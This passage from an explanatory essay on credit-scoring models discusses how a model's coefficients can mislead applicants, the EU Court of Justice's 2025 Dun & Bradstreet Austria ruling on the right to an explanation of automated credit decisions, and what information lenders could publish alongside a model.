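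The small share of changed decisions depends on the cut-off. The researchers counted a decision as changed only if the predicted risk crossed 50%. In the UK data, 4% of people default, so hardly anyone is likely to have a predicted risk above 50%, with or without the network. A lender that refuses people at a 10% risk could see many more decisions change.

They also tested the sign of each coefficient by moving the feature in the direction the coefficient marks as riskier and counting how often the full model's predicted risk fell instead. For the worst feature, this happened in 47% of cases in the Taiwan data and 43% in the UK data. An applicant who used that coefficient to predict which way the feature moves their score would do little better than guessing. A lender that publishes these checks at least shows readers how much of the model the coefficients leave out.

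### Whether a formula counts as an explanation in EU law

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and a formula alone may not satisfy it. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Yet Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It also told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found too little for her to understand her score.

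A court in Vienna then asked what the company had to disclose. The court's expert had recommended giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

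In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person whose credit is assessed automatically has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person can see.

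The ruling supports the critics' point that seeing a formula is different from understanding a decision. Sending applicants forty regression coefficients would probably not meet the standard. The court didn't consider a three-line card in plain words with the applicant's own answers filled in, but such a card would probably be enough. The ruling still allows black boxes, but the lender has to describe what the model actually did, and a loose post-hoc approximation might not do that.

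The right to an explanation covers only the decision, so lenders could comply fully and still leave applicants with false beliefs about what causes default.

### What to publish with a model

Each of the main errors calls for different information:

| Error | What would help readers catch it |
|---|---|
| Taking every condition on a path as a reason | The smallest sets of conditions that guarantee the decision, and the changes that would reverse it |
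| Trusting an unstable weight | A range for each weight and for the sum of overlapping weights, and a list of any signs the developer imposed |
| Taking a missing feature to be irrelevant | A list of the features the developer tried, and two or three different models that predict about as well |
| Taking a weight as evidence about the outcome | Each feature's own relation to the outcome, next to its weight |
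| Taking a weight as the effect of an action | How people came to be in the records, how they were treated, and which decisions the model can't guide |
| Overlooking protected information | Refusals and mistakes by group, with a description of the people tested |

For the address line on the loan card, the lender could publish an entry like this, using the earlier figures for 10,000 past borrowers:

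- A stay of under two years adds 1 point.
- Of past borrowers with a short stay, 11% defaulted, compared with 6.4% of the others.
- The line would add no points if the model included recent migration.
- It applies to 71% of recent migrants and 12% of everyone else.
- The records don't show that staying longer at an address prevents default.

Readers of this entry will find it hard to believe that the line is neutral between groups or that moving house causes default. If a lender doesn't record migration, a regulator with its own test data would have to supply that part.

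The full set of entries would also be too long for most applicants. Haufe and colleagues point out that regulators, doctors and developers ask different questions and that no single explanation can answer them all. Ana needs only a short letter that separates advice on getting the loan from advice on avoiding default. The regulator needs the results by group, and the developer needs the ranges and the alternative models. Loan officers probably need the least, perhaps only a warning when an application is unusual.

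A lender that uses a black box should publish the same information, with measures of importance in place of weights. It should also report how often the explanation and the model lead to different decisions at the cut-off it uses to refuse applicants.
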